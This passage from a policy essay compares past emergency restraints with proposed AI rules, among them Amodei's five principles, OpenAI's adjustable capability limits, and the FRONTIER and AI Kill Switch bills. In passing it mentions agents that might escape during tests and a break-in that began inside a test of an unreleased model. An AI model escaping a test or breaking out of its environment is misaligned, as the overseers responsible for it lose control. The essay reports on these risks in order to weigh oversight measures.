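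The funding pause lasted just over three years. NIH lifted it in December 2017, when a new framework required a special review of such experiments before the government paid for them. Reviewers examined only a handful of projects under the framework, which critics took as a sign that its definition was too narrow. In May 2024 the White House published a broader policy, to begin a year later. The day before it was due to take effect, President Trump ordered officials to replace it within 120 days and to suspend funding for dangerous experiments in the meantime. They missed the deadline and had apparently still not published a replacement in early 2026.

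Over 14 years, the same research went through a voluntary pause, a restart, a funding pause, a review system and another funding pause. The voluntary pause did not lead directly to lasting rules. Officials acted when new accidents, and later a new administration, revived the issue. The biologists of 1974 avoided this by planning the rules while their moratorium was still in force.

### The speed limit of 1974–95

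Laws can outlast the emergency they were written for. In November 1973, after Arab oil producers cut off supplies to the United States, President Nixon asked the states to lower their speed limits to 50 miles an hour and asked drivers to save petrol. Some states complied. On 2 January 1974 he signed a law that withheld federal highway money from any state with a limit above 55.

The oil embargo ended in March 1974, and the speed limit law was due to expire by the middle of 1975. But road deaths had fallen from about 54,000 in 1973 to about 45,000 in 1974. The limit was not the only cause, since people also drove less that year, but the drop gave supporters a safety argument for keeping it. Congress made the limit permanent in January 1975. Insurers and road safety groups went on defending it long after petrol was plentiful again.

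The national 55 mph speed limit never saved much fuel, probably 1% or 2% of what drivers used. A National Research Council committee estimated in 1984 that it was saving 2,000 to 4,000 lives a year, though it made journeys longer for everyone. By then most drivers on many rural highways were breaking it. Montana fined them $5 for wasting fuel. Congress let states raise the limit to 65 mph on rural interstates in 1987 and repealed the national limit in 1995.

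The limit lasted 21 years, about 20 years too long for an emergency measure to save oil. It may have been worth keeping as a safety law, but Congress did not debate it as one when it passed the original act. A temporary measure can become permanent without anyone having had to argue at the start that it should.

### Organisations with a reason to continue

The same oil crisis led 16 countries to agree in November 1974 to set up the International Energy Agency in Paris. The agency still exists, and its members must hold oil stocks and have plans ready to restrain demand if supplies fail. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the agency published a ten-point plan for using less oil, and the first point was to lower motorway speed limits.

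Over the intervening 48 years, the agency's staff preserved the ability to ask for lower consumption again, though they had not kept anyone's consumption down. Measures were already worked out, and governments had already committed to having some. This kind of persistence may raise A in the next emergency, but it does not raise B in the formula.

Restraint can last, whether or not it still does any good, when staff or companies have an interest in continuing it. Staff need a budget and a purpose, so they have reason to look for new work when the old danger recedes. The committee that NIH created for recombinant DNA moved on to reviewing gene therapy and survived until 2019. Companies can benefit too, as Japan's larger car exporters did when quotas protected them from smaller rivals.

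### Higgs's argument and the case for expiry dates

The economic historian Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that government grows quickly in a crisis and shrinks afterwards, but rarely gives up all its emergency powers and ends up larger than it would have been without the crisis. He thought the new arrangements last because officials and the businesses that benefit defend them, courts that upheld them under pressure have set precedents, and, most importantly, the public gets used to them.

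The Trading with the Enemy Act illustrates the argument. Congress passed it in 1917 to control dealings with Germany. In 1933 President Roosevelt relied on it to close the banks, and Congress amended it within days to cover peacetime emergencies. President Truman's officials considered using the amended power against inflation in 1951, and President Johnson used it in 1968 to limit American companies' investment abroad.

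Many emergency measures ended promptly. Hoover's food rules ended soon after the armistice, the press code ended when Japan surrendered, and the credit committees lasted 14 months. The legal power to impose restrictions survived more often than the restrictions themselves. It is also hard to show that past crises made government larger, since it would probably have grown anyway as countries became richer and their populations older.

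Higgs's argument implies that a review scheme officials design to catch dangerous AI models could later help them favour some companies and punish others. The scheme would be least accountable if outsiders could not read it, as with the one completed in August.

The usual remedy is an expiry date. It forces supporters to make their case again with better evidence, and it makes a measure easier to accept in the first place. But an expiry date achieves little if it is easy to remove or renew. Congress removed the one on the speed limit. The emergency that President Carter declared over Iran in 1979 was still in force more than 45 years later, because each president has renewed it annually. Members of both parties have therefore proposed that emergencies end after 30 days unless Congress votes to continue them.

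A fixed end date also encourages rivals to race, so a review date is safer. Officials would have to decide by the review date, on published evidence, whether to tighten, loosen or end the limit, and nobody could be sure of their choice beforehand.

### What would remain at the AI companies

If the alarm of 2026 passed, the companies would keep some of what they have changed.

| Change | How easily the company could reverse it | Effect on the pace of development |
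|---|---|---|
| Staff moved to safety and security | Within weeks | Slows work on capabilities while they are away |
| Isolated computing clusters and repaired flaws | With some effort, and little reason to | Small, since training can continue there |
| Closer monitoring of models | Quickly, and it would free computing power | Slight slowing |
| Safety cases and waiting periods | By changing its own policy | Direct, for as long as the company keeps them |
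| Embedded evaluators | By letting the agreements lapse | None directly, but others may notice a reversal |

The isolated clusters and the repairs are the most likely to last, because the company has already paid for them and they protect it from theft. They keep working when nobody is thinking about them, but new software brings new flaws, so this part of B would shrink without maintenance.

It is harder to predict whether the staff moves will last. Anthropic's latest transfers to security include some people who led work on capabilities, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* (2026). After a year in security they may not want to return, and their managers will have budgets and projects to defend. But a company that falls behind can overrule them. The product engineers whom Anthropic moved in the summer could always return to their old jobs.

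Review procedures last only as long as the policy that contains them. Diario TI reports that Amodei presents Anthropic's voluntary steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments. In February 2026, Anthropic also dropped its earlier promise to pause, showing that it will rewrite such a rule under competitive pressure.

Evaluators could play the same role as the energy agency's staff. Accenture, for example, will want its new evaluation business to continue, which gives it a reason to argue for more evaluation.

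Nearly all the measures that would outlast the emergency make training safer without slowing it. They suit the danger that thieves steal a model or that agents escape during a test, but they do much less if the danger is that AI is advancing faster than people can understand it. A company can cancel the measures that slow development directly by issuing a new policy document.

### Amodei's five principles for federal law

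On 30 November 2026 Amodei proposed turning several of these measures into law. He set out five principles for legislation that would bind only companies at the frontier:

1. Companies would assess a new frontier model's risks before training it or using it internally, as well as before selling it, and would publicly disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test and audit models, and the government could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.
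3. Every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, much as bank supervisors work inside large banks.
4. A "speed limit" would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor with no human involvement. For the first 60 to 90 days, companies could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones.
5. The government could block models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

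The second and fifth principles would give a request to delay training the clear legal backing it now lacks. The fourth would lengthen Anthropic's own 14-day rule and apply it to its rivals too. In *Anthropic CEO calls for AI 'speed limits', delays next frontier model* (Gupta, 2026), Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps the reaction in a nuclear reactor from running away. An agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt.

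Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas. He would also leave companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they had obeyed every rule. Mowshowitz agrees with both points.

#### How much the waiting period would slow

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers Anthropic's 14-day wait absurdly short. He supposes, optimistically in his own view, that six more generations of Claude would follow once self-improvement takes off. Waiting 14 days after each would add 84 days in all, while waiting the legal minimum of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months.

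Adding up the waits overstates the delay, because researchers can keep using the previous model during each wait. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and full automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. These are medians of wide distributions, and Lifland generously assumes that the rule begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

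Amodei's rule would cover models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could release a series of modest upgrades, none significant by itself. The exemption for safety work is also a weak point. Tech Trenches objects that under the voluntary version Anthropic decides for itself what counts as safety work. For example, if a new model writes a tool that spots faults during training, the tool makes training both safer and faster. A law would at least let an agency or an evaluator decide such cases.

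#### Caps, China and the regulator

Amodei considered capping the computing power that companies use to make AI more capable, but preferred thresholds set by a qualified agency. Lifland favours caps. Inspectors could check a cap by measuring computing use, but to apply a threshold they must judge whether safety has improved enough, and there is no agreed way to measure that. Thresholds have the advantage of not restricting harmless work. Lifland supports the first three principles and accepts that the government should be able to block models, though he expects disputed judgement calls whatever the procedure.

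Lifland's deeper disagreement with Amodei is about how much time is needed. Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks very small, but Lifland thinks this would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the pause to seek an agreement with Beijing. If he is right, none of the five principles is enough, because they bind only companies under American law.

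Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects to the plan, complaining that Amodei says a great deal about controlling AI but nothing about controlling the officials who could switch it off. The June order against Anthropic shows that his worry is reasonable. Amodei answers that any decision to block a model should follow a well-defined administrative process. This would reduce the danger of arbitrary decisions but not remove it.

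Critics also accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture, in which a leading company shapes the rules to keep competitors out. In October, the leak of a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress gave them an argument. UA.News reports that one of the company's lobbyists then promised to revise the bill, including the part on whether federal rules would override state ones. The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that capture usually happens slowly and out of sight, whereas the debate over AI rules is public and most people distrust the industry.

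### OpenAI's adjustable limits

A few hours after Amodei's essay, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Their first principle is to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They argue that people could lose control of even a system that does what its developers intend if nobody could understand it. The limits could rise as confidence in safety measures grows and as people become more capable.

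The second principle is that a developer should have to show it has adequate safeguards each time its models are about to pass a set capability threshold. The test at the first threshold would mainly be whether people can still monitor what a model is doing. OpenAI would set the thresholds using perplexity, the measure of prediction error that Pachocki proposed, alongside other evaluations.

Adjustable limits avoid the fault of the speed limit law because they come with a reason for loosening them. The NIH guidelines worked this way, and scientists trusted them partly because the restrictions eased as the evidence improved. But NIH paid for the research and didn't compete with the laboratories it supervised. If AI companies decide together when they are confident enough to loosen the limits, they will be deciding under commercial pressure and may mistake the passing of an alarm for growing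 confidence.

The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits. UA.News points out that OpenAI explains neither the government's role nor what would happen to a company that broke the limits, while Amodei names agencies, auditors and powers. Altman acknowledged that the proposal was a high-level idea whose details would matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

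An agency could combine the two proposals by using OpenAI's thresholds to decide when Amodei's fifth principle applies. OpenAI has a practical reason to want common rules, since it says it paused in September at a "real competitive cost" without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards. It says it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, and that every frontier laboratory should be willing to promise the same.

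### The bills in Congress

As of early December 2026, Congress had passed neither proposal, and no bill introduced so far appears to contain Amodei's waiting period. The bill closest to his principles is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced with others on 23 July.

The bill would require risk-management plans, independent audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It covers only developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. The commerce secretary could also suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The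 New Congress* (2026). This power over training would be far clearer than any the government has now, but it is meant for an immediate danger and would not support a gradual slowdown.

The sponsors no longer agree on the text. The original version would have stopped states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reports. On 19 November Trahan published an outline, but not the full text, of a version that would let stronger state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Her version would also require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him.

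Obernolte co-wrote an AI bill in the summer and hopes the House will approve it before the new Congress meets on 3 January, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). The bill would give CAISI, the government's AI testing office, $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. That would fund the office's staff and work for three years, even if public concern faded.

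Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident. Companies that defied an emergency order could face penalties of $20 million a day. The bill's sponsor, Ted Lieu, will join the House Democratic leadership in January, but the bill is still in committee. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out a gap in the bill, which covers only systems that companies offer to others and incidents outside structured tests. The Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI had disclosed two days before Lieu introduced the bill, began inside a test and involved an unreleased model.

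The new Congress will be friendlier to regulation. Democrats will have at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a veto takes 67 there and 290 in the House. A law that Trump opposes would therefore need many Republican votes.

In one exit poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. That attention may fade before a bill reaches a vote. A permanent congressional committee on AI would give its members and staff a reason to keep working on the subject even then. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against even a temporary panel because it would take over part of their jurisdiction.
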